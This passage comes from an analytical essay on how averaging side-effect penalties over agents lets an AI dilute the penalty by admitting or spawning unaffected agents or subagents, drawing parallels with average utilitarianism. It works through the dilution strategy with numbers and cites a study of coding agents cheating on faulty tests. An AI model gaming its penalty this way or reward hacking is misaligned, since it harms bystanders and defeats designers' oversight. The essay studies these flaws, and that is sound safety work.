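The future-task method avoids this multiplication. Krakovna and colleagues scale the extra reward at each step by one minus the discount factor, and give it full weight only at the last step. If the situation stays the same, the discounted rewards add up to one full reward. An average-based penalty weighted the same way would leave c undivided.

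Alamdari and colleagues apply the penalty only at the end of the AI's task. If a rule counted whoever was present then, the newcomers would need to be there for only one step, so the robot chef could leave the door locked until it had nearly finished. A penalty at the end can also give an AI a reason never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen with their expected-return formula if the AI loses points at every step, later rewards aren't discounted and finishing is possible. Losing points at every step also discourages slow recruiting. If the AI loses 1 point per step and needs a whole step to admit one agent, then c is 1, and in the standard case it admits nobody.

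The order of events matters under stepwise inaction, another baseline that Krakovna and colleagues examined. At each step, this method compares the current state with the state the AI would have reached by doing nothing in that step alone. The AI is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change, so agents added afterwards can't reduce that penalty. To reduce it, the AI has to add them before it does the harm. By then they are part of the baseline, and the penalty counts anything they later lose.

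### Losses the AI did not cause

An AI may also have a reason to add agents when it has harmed nobody. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty includes everything that has gone wrong since the AI started, whoever caused it. Suppose a power cut thaws one student's frozen food, and the student loses 100 points. The robot didn't cause this, but its penalty rises to 10. If it lets in ten other students, the penalty falls to 5. Adding 0.25 points for each newcomer brings the total to 7.5, which is still less than 10. The interference test would reveal this problem, because doing nothing no longer gives the lowest penalty.

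An AI in this position is also penalized less for the harm it does cause. Suppose that accidents have already taken 300 points from the ten bystanders. The AI adds about 25 agents, which brings its combined cost to 14.8. If it then takes 100 points from someone itself, the lowest combined cost it can reach is 17.5. That harm raises its combined cost by 2.7 points. The increase would be 7.5 if the accidents had never happened, and 10 with a fixed list.

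An inaction baseline removes these losses from the calculation, which Krakovna and colleagues describe as its purpose. It stops the AI from adding agents in response to other people's accidents, but the AI can still add them to lower its average penalty for harm it causes itself.

### The conditions in words

Adding agents pays when all of these conditions hold:

- The designer divides the total loss by the number of agents counted.
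- The AI's own actions can change that number before it pays the penalty.
- The agents already counted have lost something, and each newcomer adds less to the total loss than the current average.
- The newcomers cost the AI less than they save it over the whole period in which it pays the penalty.
- The AI has some way of finding this out.

An AI that plans with a model of its own reward can meet the last condition by calculation. An AI that learns by trial and error can meet it only if it adds agents during training, perhaps by accident, and receives more reward as a result.

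Current language models can also act on a scoring rule described to them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told them not to write code aimed at the test. When the instructions also said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. All these agents used one OpenAI model. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The experiments involved no penalties or averages, but they suggest that some models would need only a description of the rule to act on it.

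### What it costs to start an AI agent

An AI that starts other AI agents can add far more of them than a robot that admits people can, because the robot is limited to people who are willing to come. In 2026, starting agents takes very little effort. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature of the company's coding tool that has the Claude model write a script to run tens to hundreds of subagents in one session. According to Anthropic's documentation, one command starts a single subagent and another starts one for every item in a list, so a script for five hundred agents is hardly longer than a script for five.

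This is another case of bulk admission. Suppose the AI loses 1 point per step, as in many of the simulations by Alamdari and colleagues, and can run such a script in one step. If it starts ninety unaffected agents in the standard case, it loses 1 point for the step and 1 for the penalty. The harmful act then only has to earn the AI 2 points to be worthwhile.

Adding agents also costs little money. In *CityReal*, Bougie, Ye and Watanabe (2026) simulated residents of Tokyo with language-model agents that plan their days, travel around the city and remember what they liked. They compared the running costs of six such systems on a small OpenAI model. A thousand agents cost between $3.46 and $23.60 per simulated day, with their own system at $6.76. Costs rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents, so ninety agents in their system would cost about 61 cents a day.

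Those agents are busy, but an agent added only to be counted could do almost nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulations with more than 10,000 agents, and software that supports up to a million. One of these systems, OASIS, reduces computation by leaving some agents inactive part of the time and by not calling a language model for every action. An idle agent adds as much to n as a busy one unless the designer's rule treats them differently.

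Writing a new agent program costs more than running another copy of an old one. In *ADK Arena* (2026), language models wrote 408 agent programs using 51 software frameworks, at an average cost of $0.60 to $3.40 per program depending on the framework, and 57% of the programs passed all the checks. At those prices, ninety different programs would cost between $54 and $306, even if every one worked. An AI would have a reason to spend that much only if copies were not counted in the penalty.

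Agents that do real work cost even more. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared a single coding agent with one that delegates to subagents, on tasks such as building a whole program from a specification. On randomly drawn tasks, the delegating agent's pass rate on hidden tests was only 1 to 5 percentage points higher, at up to 3.8 times the cost. Delegation helped more on hard tasks.

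For dilution, c is what it takes to add a newcomer minus what the newcomer contributes to the task. If a helper contributes more than it takes to add, c is negative, and the AI has a good reason to start it even without the smaller penalty. On a hard coding job, an AI might start ninety helpers for ordinary reasons, and nobody looking at them would see anything unusual. Under a rule that counts those helpers, the AI's penalty for deleting a colleague's files could then be a tenth of what was intended.

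A bill in dollars also deters the AI only if the designer includes it in the reward. If the owner pays for the computing and the AI's reward covers only the task and the penalty, c is zero for the AI. Limits in the software then matter more than prices. Trilogy AI's *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows* reports that Anthropic's tool allows 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run. According to Anthropic's documentation, users normally see a warning, which doesn't stop the run, when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is on course to use more than 1.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). Anthropic introduced these limits to control costs. In the standard case, adding 25 unaffected agents would lower the penalty from 10 to 2.9 without setting off the warning.

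### Whether AI agents count

Adding cheap AI agents can lower the average penalty only if the average includes them. Alamdari and colleagues write mostly about people. Their 2022 paper covers effects on others in the environment, "most notably humans", and in 2024 Alamdari and colleagues refer to "other (human) agents". Their formulas require only that each agent has a value function, and the other agents in their simulations are software. A designer could therefore apply the formulas to people alone or to both people and programs.

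If only people count, c is the cost of bringing in another person. That is usually far higher than the cost of starting a program, although unlocking a door to let in ten students is nearly as easy. A designer might still want to count programs, because people increasingly work through them. If an office AI corrupts a shared calendar, a colleague may notice only that their own assistant has stopped booking meetings. A rule covering every agent with access to the calendar would protect that assistant, but it would also cover any helpers the office AI gave access to.

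The designer would then have to define what one agent is. Vaid reports 20,111 agents, counting each live model session that submitted work once per round, so one experiment with 408 agents and three rounds contributes 1,224. This is sensible for reporting an experiment, but in a penalty it would let an AI triple the number of newcomers by running the same helpers for three rounds. The limits in Claude Code show how much the definition can matter. If the ten bystanders of the standard case were averaged with every subagent running when the penalty is applied, sixteen unaffected subagents would lower it from 10 to 3.8. If the rule counted every subagent that had run at any point, a thousand of them would lower it to 0.1.

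## Why would an AI favour agents who are easily satisfied?

A penalty that counts only losses is the same whether a newcomer is happy or miserable, as long as the AI doesn't make it worse off. But a level-based score, which averages how well off agents are, rises whenever the AI adds someone better off than the current average, so the AI has a reason to be selective about whom it adds.

Suppose ten bystanders each have a value of 5, and the AI harms none of them. If ten newcomers with a value of 10 arrive, the average rises from 5 to 7.5. In general, when m newcomers with value v join n agents whose average value is a,

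rise in the average = m × (v − a) / (n + m)

The ten bystanders are each 5 points below the newcomers' level, a total shortfall of 50 points, so the new average is 10 − 50/N, where N is the final number of agents. This has the same form as the earlier formula for the fall in the average loss, but the newcomers dilute this shortfall instead of the total loss L. If the score has a weight of 1 and the AI gives up 0.25 points for each newcomer, it adds four of them, although nobody has lost anything.

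An AI judged on the average value across agents benefits especially from adding agents who are easily satisfied. In the kitchen simulations of Alamdari and colleagues, each agent loses a point for every action, so agents with shorter tasks have higher values. Without discounting, a cook who needs twenty steps has a value of −20, and a visitor who needs two steps to get a glass of water has a value of −2. If ten visitors join ten cooks, the average rises from −20 to −11, even though every cook still needs twenty steps. The AI also has a reason to keep out people with long tasks, much as a recommender system could raise its average rating by changing who uses it.

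### Levels inside the negative-change formula

The negative-change formula of Alamdari and colleagues equals the average starting value minus the average loss. If the AI can change which agents are included, it can raise the average starting value, which makes the formula partly level-based.

The table shows the formula's results for the ten bystanders who start at 5, assuming that each newcomer's starting value is its value on arrival.

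| What the AI does | Average starting value | Average loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Raises all ten bystanders to 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lowers all ten bystanders to 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Adds ten newcomers at 10 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Lowers the bystanders to 3 and adds the newcomers | 7.5 | 1 | 6.5 |

In the last row, the AI has harmed every original bystander and still scores 6.5, compared with 5 for doing nothing. Adding the newcomers without harming anyone would score 7.5, so the harm lowers the score by 1 point instead of 2, because the original bystanders now make up only half of the average. With a weight of 1 on the score, a harmful shortcut worth 1.5 points therefore benefits the AI only after the newcomers arrive.

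The second row is also odd, because the AI earns nothing by doubling the value of all ten bystanders but earns 2.5 points by bringing in ten strangers who already have that value.

An AI that does harm and adds newcomers scores more than one that does nothing whenever

m × (v − a) > L

Here each newcomer is 5 points above the old average and the total loss is 20, so four newcomers exactly offset the loss and a fifth raises the average above its old level. Ten newcomers could offset a loss of 50, which is everything the bystanders had.

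A designer can remove this effect by leaving out the starting values and penalizing only the average loss. This doesn't change the AI's choices when the group of agents is fixed, and it no longer matters how well off a newcomer is. But adding newcomers who lose nothing still lowers the average loss.

### The value of someone who wasn't there

The negative-change formula needs a starting value for every agent in the average. The assumption that newcomers lose nothing determines the second term, but the designer still has to choose a value for the first.

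The people whom the robot chef admits existed beforehand, so the designer can work out how well off they were. The formula counts each person at the lower of their values before and after the kitchen is unlocked, which gives the robot a reason to admit people who don't need the kitchen and keep out those who do. Suppose that ten students from another floor have nowhere to cook, which gives them a value of 0, and that unlocking the kitchen raises it to 10. They still count as 0, so admitting them lowers the average from 5 to 2.5. Ten visitors who only want tap water and already have a tap upstairs have a value of 10 before and after, so admitting them instead would raise the average to 7.5.

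Agents that the AI creates have no earlier value, so the designer could enter 0 for them. On a scale where bystanders have a value of 5, the formula then counts each created agent as 0, which gives the AI a reason to create nobody, not even useful helpers. But where agents lose a point per step, 0 is the highest possible value. The formula takes the lower of 0 and −2 for a newly created agent with a two-step task, so adding that agent still raises the average of a group of cooks at −20.

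Entering any starting value for an agent who doesn't yet exist assumes that existing can be better or worse for the agent than not existing, and philosophers disagree about whether it can be. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2014), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, consider this question for a person who would have a good life. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, describes a button that would bring a woman named Eve into existence for sixty happy years, at no cost or benefit to anyone else. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists, so the outcome isn't worse for her. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has no starting value to enter for Eve.

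### Points on different scales

A level-based score also needs a common scale for different agents' values, and a stricter one than a penalty on losses needs. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the standard theory of utility to explain the difficulty. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the agent's choices, so those choices can't show which version to compare with another agent's utilities.

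Both changes affect a level-based average. If an AI writes the reward function of a helper it creates, it can give the helper a value of 100 instead of 10 without changing what the helper does. One such helper raises the average of the ten bystanders from 5 to 13.6, more than any number of newcomers at 10 could. Losses are differences between two values, so adding a constant leaves them alone, but multiplication does not. (An unaffected newcomer loses zero on any scale, so ordinary dilution works without any manipulation of this kind.)

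Alamdari and colleagues suggest that a designer might use the caring coefficients to correct for differences in scale between agents' values, but warn that the right coefficients may be hard to find. A designer could instead rescale every agent's values so that its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. That stops the AI from inflating a helper's value, but an agent satisfied in almost any state then scores close to 1 almost all the time, which makes it the ideal agent for the AI to add. Shulman and Bostrom object to methods that give all agents an equal say partly because a digital thermostat might count for as much as a complex mind.

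Some philosophers have tried to build a common scale out of extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Greaves and Lederman concluded in 2018 that these make more sense than critics had supposed but still don't offer a promising way to compare people's well-being. John Broome argued in a chapter of *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels, 1998) that extended preferences can't make such comparisons possible if preferences are only rankings of outcomes. A designer who wants a common scale will therefore have to justify it with something more than the agents' preferences.

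### Adding values up instead of averaging them

Using a total instead of an average stops added agents from diluting losses, but the AI can still gain by adding agents if it is scored on how high everyone's values are. If its reward is the sum of those values, adding anyone whose value is above zero increases it. Suppose there are ten bystanders, each with a value of 5. Adding one newcomer with a value of 1 raises the total from 50 to 51, although the average falls to 4.6. If the AI lowers all ten bystanders from 5 to 3, twenty such newcomers make up for the lost 20 points, and a twenty-first puts the AI ahead.

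If an AI maximizes the total of all agents' values, whether it favours more agents depends heavily on where zero is. In a kitchen where agents lose a point for every step, all values are negative, so the AI would favour an empty kitchen. Adding 100 to each agent's value would make it favour a crowded one. Maximizing the average avoids this problem if the designer adds the same constant for everyone, because the newcomers' advantage over the old average stays the same.

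### Does satisfying a created preference benefit anyone?

So far a newcomer's high value has been only a number in a formula. But if agents with easily met goals really are well off, part of the rise from 5 to 7.5 is a real improvement, and a designer might welcome it.

Shulman and Bostrom think people could build digital minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist or that somebody presses a certain red button once. If a preference is just whatever best explains goal-directed behavior, such a mind doesn't have to be conscious. Some theories of well-being count only reasonable preferences, or only those the mind endorses on reflection. Shulman and Bostrom expect designers could meet most such conditions too, for example by giving digital minds friendship and achievement in virtual reality. On theories that equate well-being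 with satisfied preferences, these minds would get a great deal of well-being from very few resources.

Whether anyone benefits depends on whether it is good to create a preference and satisfy it. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, sets out arguments on both sides, mainly about new desires within one person's life. One argument in favour is that introducing a friend to a dish or hobby they come to love seems to do them good, even though they had no desire for it before. Another is that giving someone a desire that will go unfulfilled seems bad, so it would be odd if giving them a fulfilled one counted for nothing. A third is that early death seems bad for a newborn baby, even though the baby has no desires about later life that death could frustrate, and counting the satisfied desires the baby would have gone on to form explains why.

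The argument that people don't benefit from being given a desire and having it satisfied relies on stranger examples. Derek Parfit imagined a drug whose only effect is to make a person wake each morning with a strong desire for more of it, which the person can always satisfy at once. Christoph Fehige imagined painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her wish for exactly that. Few people think this does Kate a favor. As Dietz puts it, changing desires to fit the world may look like a kind of cheating.

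Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends a general version of this answer, which he calls antifrustrationism. On this view, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, and only frustrated ones make the world worse. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, compares the view with three other ways of measuring one person's well-being. The differences show when a person with ten equally strong desires, five of them satisfied, forms ten more that are satisfied from the start, such as the desire that 1 + 1 equal 2.

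| Rule | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Satisfied desires | 5 | 15 |
| Proportionalism | Satisfied desires divided by all desires | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Differentialism | Satisfied minus frustrated desires | 0 | 10 |
| Antifrustrationism | Frustrated desires, counted as negative | −5 | −5 |

Proportionalism applies the level-based average to desires instead of agents, so adding satisfied trivial desires raises it just as adding contented agents raises the original average. Only antifrustrationism gives no credit for such desires. It resembles a penalty on total loss, but it measures frustration against complete satisfaction, while the penalty measures loss against the baseline. Someone who has always been frustrated therefore counts for Fehige but hasn't lost anything. Antifrustrationism also resists trivial desires only because it adds frustrations up. Averaging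 them over people, as Chao's negative average preference utilitarianism does, removes that resistance.

Antifrustrationism has implications that are hard to accept. Dietz notes that it implies that a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better for the person than never having been born, and that a single frustrated desire makes it worse. Hemmerich describes Beth, a prisoner who could probably escape through a tunnel but could also take a pill that removes her desire to be free. Because the escape might fail and the pill can't fail, antifrustrationism implies that the pill is the better choice. Hemmerich rejects the view for such reasons, but he also finds it implausible that desires like the one about 1 + 1 make anybody better off, and he treats the problem as a challenge to desire-based theories.

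Dietz considers a compromise that suits the AI's situation. Suppose that someone hypnotizes a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Giving her the desire may do her no good, but once she has it, getting the book does. So perhaps someone deciding whether to create a desire shouldn't count its satisfaction as a benefit, but everyone else should, and so should the creator once the desire exists. An AI that followed this rule would get no credit for the contentment of an agent it was about to create, but would have to consider the agent's interests once the agent existed. Dietz sees a drawback to the rule as a theory of well-being, because it makes how well someone's life goes depend on who is judging it and when. That objection has less force against a rule for assigning reward, which doesn't have to define well-being.

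Designing a side-effect penalty doesn't require settling this dispute. If creating contented agents doesn't benefit them, a level-based score rewards the AI for nothing when it creates them. If it does benefit them, the bystanders who fell from 5 to 3 still get nothing back, and the penalty was meant to make the AI avoid their losses.

### Building agents to be content

A high value in a reward function may be weak evidence of well-being. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that people should take seriously the possibility that AI systems have wellbeing, but does not claim to prove that they do. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that if an Aristotelian view of the good life is roughly right, highly intelligent agents could flourish only by pursuing complex projects of their own, with a sense of dignity and some willingness to resist interference. On this view, an intelligent agent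 that wanted only fourteen stars would not flourish, even though it would have the highest possible value.

If such agents did matter morally, making them content might itself wrong them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel opens his blog post *New Paper in Draft* (2025) with Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who ends up in a junkyard looking back serenely on her years of service. In the paper, *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), he argues that an AI with moral standing like a human's should generally not be built to always put human interests and goals first, because a person with proper self-respect wouldn't always do so, however happy the arrangement made them. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks designing such AIs to be willing servants would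 violate their autonomy.

Shulman and Bostrom are more open to choosing an AI's preferences. Parents who engineer a child's desires depart from a default, the desires the child would otherwise have had. Programmers may have no such default, since they have to train the system towards something. They might also be able to build a mind without suppressed desires that conflict with the engineered ones. These arguments support choosing contented preferences for a mind that somebody has good reason to create, but they offer less support to an AI that creates minds only to improve its own score.

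Such an AI would also have little reason to keep these agents once they had been counted. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software minds are easy to delete and replace, and that dying young may be a serious deprivation for a mind that could have lived a long time. But an agent that wants only fourteen stars wouldn't count its deletion as a loss, because its one preference would stay satisfied after it was gone.

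## How far does the parallel with average utilitarianism go?

Average utilitarianism holds that one outcome is better than another if people's lives go better on average. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, calls this the Average Principle. Its main rival, total utilitarianism, adds up everyone's well-being instead. The two theories agree whenever every option contains the same number of people, because dividing each total by the same number doesn't change their order. They disagree only when a choice affects how many people there are, which is also when dilution becomes possible.

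Average utilitarianism usually averages over everyone who ever lives, counting each whole life once. Parfit explains that averaging over only the people alive at a given time would imply that it would have been better if all but the best-off had dropped dead. When whole lives count, people who die early stay in the average, usually with a worse life than they would otherwise have had. Hibbard took a similar precaution by keeping the dead on his AI's list with a rating of zero.

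The average view is appealing partly because it avoids what Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that, for any ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even if its members' lives were barely worth living and contained nothing good except "muzak and potatoes". On the average view, the larger population is worse however many such lives it contains, because its average is lower. *In defence of repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and argues that the theories devised to avoid it have consequences that are even more counterintuitive.

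Designers divide by n for other reasons, to keep the penalty in a workable range and to allow for uncertainty about whom the AI will affect. They can therefore run into the average view's problems without needing its main benefit.

### Improving the average by adding people

Average utilitarianism scores an outcome by people's average level of well-being, so adding people who are better off than average raises the score. Parfit notes that this view could imply that it would be best if only Norwegians had children from now on, supposing that they are the best-off nation. The average could rise without any Norwegian becoming happier. Parfit writes that a similar way of raising the level of the worst-off group "has no moral merit".

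Adding unharmed agents lowers an average-based penalty in much the same way that adding well-off people raises average wellbeing. Average utilitarianism is easier to defend here, though, because the newcomers presumably enjoy their lives, so the new outcome contains something good that the old one lacked. An unharmed agent lowers the AI's penalty only by increasing the number of agents that the total is divided by.

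The average view also has the opposite problem. If everyone has a well-being of 100, adding a person at 99 counts as making the outcome worse. Greaves finds this puzzling in *Population axiology*, because the extra people hurt nobody and are, if anything, glad to be alive. An average-loss penalty doesn't have this problem, because an unharmed newcomer has the lowest possible loss and so can't raise the average. Its fault is that it rewards such additions, a flaw that the "no mere addition" axiom for poverty measures is meant to rule out.

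### Ninety new victims

A harsher objection to the average view involves lives of torment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) reports Parfit's point that the view would rank a world containing one person in constant torture below a world of millions whose lives were only slightly less terrible. In a version from Nebel's *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (2015), the first person is in both worlds. That person has a well-being of −10, and adding many people at −9 raises the average. Nebel calls this result absurd and considers objections from lives not worth living the most decisive against the theory.

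An average-loss penalty gives the same kind of result. The table compares groups that the AI could admit, starting from the standard case in which one of ten bystanders has lost 100 points.

| Agents admitted | Total loss | Agents counted | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10.00 |
| One who loses nothing | 100 | 11 | 9.09 |
| Two who lose 1 each | 102 | 12 | 8.50 |
| Ninety who lose 1 each | 190 | 100 | 1.90 |
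| Ninety who lose 8 each | 820 | 100 | 8.20 |

The AI gets a lower penalty by admitting ninety students whom it harms than by admitting one whom it doesn't. This holds even if each of the ninety loses 8 points, which makes the total loss more than eight times as high as with the one unharmed student. If each harmed newcomer loses only one point, admitting two of them is enough to get a lower penalty than admitting one unharmed student.

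This resembles the Sadistic Conclusion, which Gustaf Arrhenius described in 2000. A theory implies this conclusion if it can rank adding people with bad lives above adding people with good ones, when neither addition affects anyone else. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) shows how the average view does this. If ten people each have a well-being of 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 99/11, or 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 102/12, or 8.5. The average view therefore ranks adding the one person with a bad life higher. The third row of the table uses the same fraction, 102/12, but there the numbers measure loss instead of well-being, so the fall from 10 to 8.5 looks like an improvement.

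The parallel is only partial. In the example by Tarsney and colleagues, both additions lower average well-being, so an average utilitarian would prefer to add nobody. Under the penalty, both additions improve the AI's score, so the AI has a reason to seek out people to admit, as in the torment case. The victims are also less badly off than in the Sadistic Conclusion, where a person at −1 has a life that is worse than neutral. A student who loses 1 point may still have an excellent life.

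Average utilitarians have a reply to the Sadistic Conclusion that the AI's designer can't use. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, point out that average utilitarians could deny that negative well-being is meaningful. Negative well-being is well-being below a neutral level, and one natural way to define that level is as the well-being of someone who doesn't exist. But people who don't exist plausibly have no well-being. Losses, however, do have a clear zero, because a bystander who is no worse off than in the baseline has lost nothing.

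Nebel suggests changing the theory instead, to an "asymmetric utilitarianism" that ranks populations by total well-being when the average is negative and by average well-being otherwise. If a loss counts as negative well-being, every harmful outcome is ranked by its total, and adding ninety victims makes the outcome worse by lowering the total from −100 to −190. Nebel doesn't endorse the theory. One of its problems is that it ranks a population of terrible lives above a sufficiently large population of slightly bad ones. A total-loss penalty has the same feature, since it penalizes a loss of 1 point for each of 101 people more than a loss of 100 points for one person. Dividing by a fixed n doesn't remove this feature, because it shrinks both totals by the same factor.

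### A theory that permits dilution

*Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism* (Chao, 2012) proposes the moral theory closest to an average-loss penalty. The theory aims to minimize how much people's preferences are frustrated on average. Chao chose an average because minimizing total frustration would forbid nearly all births, since almost every new person would have some frustrated preferences and so add to the total. Under the average, people may have a child as long as the child's expected frustration is below average.

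That is also the condition for dilution, which requires newcomers to lose less than the current average. Chao presents it as an advantage of the theory, because it permits ordinary parents to have children. But if the goal is to lower the average, such births also improve the outcome. For example, if one of ten people has a frustration of 100 and the others have none, creating ninety people with a frustration of 1 each lowers the average from 10 to 1.9.

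Chao's reason for using an average doesn't apply to a designer. An unharmed newcomer has a loss of zero, so a penalty on total loss gives the AI no reason to keep out anyone who would neither suffer nor cause harm.

Chao accepts that the theory sometimes permits leaving the worst-off person to suffer while helping others, because this improves the average. Chao defends this as triage. When resources are limited, nearly ending one person's pain can do more good than barely reducing the pain of someone slightly worse off. This is a reasonable argument about whom to help, but it doesn't apply to adding people. Inviting healthy visitors onto a hospital ward would lower the average level of pain there without helping any patient.

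Chao also writes that the theory concerns only "necessarily existing persons". If that meant leaving everyone else out of the average, nobody could dilute it by creating people. But then a child's low expected frustration couldn't lower the average either, and Chao's argument for permitting the birth depends on comparing that frustration with the average.

### The same harm in a crowd

On the average view, whether adding a person makes things better can depend on the well-being of people who have nothing to do with them. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection. Jeff McMahan raised it in 1981, and Parfit later illustrated it with the ancient Egyptians. Suppose that a couple can have two or three children, each with a well-being of 10, and that everyone else in history is also at 10 except the ancient Egyptians. A third child raises the average if the Egyptians were at 9 and lowers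 it if they were at 11. On this view, an archaeological discovery could therefore show that the couple should not have a third child.

The same thing happens when an AI decides whom to admit. Suppose the robot chef can unlock the kitchen for a student who will then lose 4 points. In the standard case, where the average loss is 10, admitting the student lowers the penalty. If the earlier victim had lost only 20 points, the average would be 2, and admitting the student would raise it. The student loses 4 points in both cases, and that loss is unrelated to the earlier victim's.

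Averaging also makes the weight of a harm to an existing person depend on the size of the population. If we discovered that the population was twice as large as we had thought, improvements to some people's lives would be worth only half as much. Grill (2023), who defends a version of the average view in *The Sum of Averages*, finds this implausible for people alive today. Grill is more comfortable with it for people who don't exist yet, such as someone born in 2207 who will benefit from a trust fund set up today. Side-effect penalties mostly concern existing people, so Grill's objection applies in most cases.

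An AI can also lower its average penalty without adding anybody. Tarsney and colleagues ask whether a couple should avoid conceiving a child in a year when cicadas hatch, so that the child belongs to a smaller group and makes a larger difference to its average. A careless robot would instead have a reason to wait until the group is larger. If the penalty is averaged over everyone in the building, a loss of 100 adds 10 points to the penalty on a quiet day with ten people, but only 1 point during a conference with a hundred.

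Gustafsson and Spears found a related problem when outcomes are uncertain. In their example, there are two equally likely situations. Bob exists in both, while Ann exists in only one, and nothing anyone does affects her.

| Plan | Situation with Ann | Situation without Ann | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | 4 |
| Second | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | 3 |

The second plan gives Bob an even chance of 9 or 1, which is better for him than the first plan's even chance of 7 or 1. The choice makes no difference to Ann. Yet the first plan has the higher expected average, because under that plan Bob gets his good result when he is the only person in the average.

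A penalty on average loss can likewise favor the plan that is worse for the only person it affects. Suppose a kitchen is equally likely to hold ten people or a hundred. Under one plan, a student loses 100 points if the kitchen holds a hundred people and nothing otherwise. Under another, the same student loses 20 points if it holds ten and nothing otherwise. With β set to 1, the expected penalty is half of 100/100, or 0.5, for the first plan and half of 20/10, or 1, for the second. The AI chooses the first plan, although the student's possible loss is five times as large and equally likely. Here too, the AI does not influence how many people are in the kitchen. A list of names fixed in advance would prevent this choice, since n would be the same in both cases.

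### Averages in very large populations

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that when a large enough population is unaffected by a choice, average utilitarianism ranks the options as a critical-level view does. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed number, the critical level, from each person's well-being and adds up the results. With a critical level of 0, it is total utilitarianism.

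The proof starts from the formula for what happens when a group joins a background population:

change in the average = (size of group) × (group's average − background average) / (size of group + size of background)

The numerator is the group's value on a critical-level view, with the background average as the critical level. The denominator is the size of the whole population. When the background population is much larger than any group the choice could add, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends on the numerator.

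For example, suppose we can add either one person with a well-being of 10 or ten people with a well-being of 2 each. The average view favors the one person when nobody else exists, and total utilitarianism favors the ten. The next table adds background people with a well-being of 0.

| Background people | Average after adding one person at 10 | Average after adding ten people at 2 |
|---|---|---|
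| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

With more than eight background people, the average view also favors adding the ten. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is enormous. By a very conservative estimate, about 660 quadrillion mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct. If their average well-being is close to zero, as Tarsney and Thomas think plausible, average utilitarians should in practice act much like total utilitarians.

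The equivalent result for an average-loss penalty is simpler. Unaffected agents lose nothing, so the critical level is 0 and the penalty ranks harms by total loss, L. If the number of agents, n, is fixed, this is true even when n is small, because L/n rises and falls with L.

A large population still weakens the penalty, because each point of loss subtracts only β/n from the task reward. Suppose the AI can choose between two shortcuts, one causing a loss of 100 and the other a loss of 80. With β set to 1 and ten people counted, it chooses the more harmful shortcut only if that earns at least 2 more points of task reward. With a hundred people counted, an extra 0.2 points is enough. The more harmful shortcut still gets the larger penalty, but a small advantage in task reward can now outweigh the difference.

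Adding unaffected people doesn't make a shortcut that does more harm than good worthwhile to an average utilitarian, because the benefit of the task goes into the same average as the harm. Suppose a shortcut raises the user's well-being by 6 points and lowers a bystander's by 100. In a population of n, the average changes by (6 − 100)/n, which is negative for every n. Adding people might raise the average for other reasons, but the average would always be higher without the shortcut. An average-loss penalty averages only the harm, so the AI compares the full 6 points with 100/n, and the shortcut becomes worthwhile once n reaches 17.

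Tarsney and Thomas also describe a way to manipulate average utilitarians that resembles dilution, because it works by adding individuals whose lives are close to neutral. Suppose everyone in our galaxy is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small, short-lived animals with bland experiences and send us proof. Our background average would then be close to zero, and we would start acting like total utilitarians, as the Andromedans want.

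An AI that dilutes its penalty manipulates its own score rather than someone else's choices. The Andromedans' animals make average utilitarians give more weight to total welfare, while unaffected newcomers reduce the weight an AI gives to harm relative to its task. Tarsney and Thomas doubt that anyone could manipulate choices much in this way, because a large existing population would be hard to shift. A large group of bystanders would also be hard to shift, but the penalty for harming any one of them is already small.

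### What defenders of averaging can say

The best-known argument for the average view comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of living each of the lives in a population. The observer's expected well-being is the population's average, so the observer should prefer the population with the higher average. Parfit objected that the observer isn't impartial, because the argument assumes that the observer will exist. He compared this to choosing principles that harm women while knowing that one is a man. Nebel replies that those principles would harm women who exist, whereas nobody is harmed by never existing.

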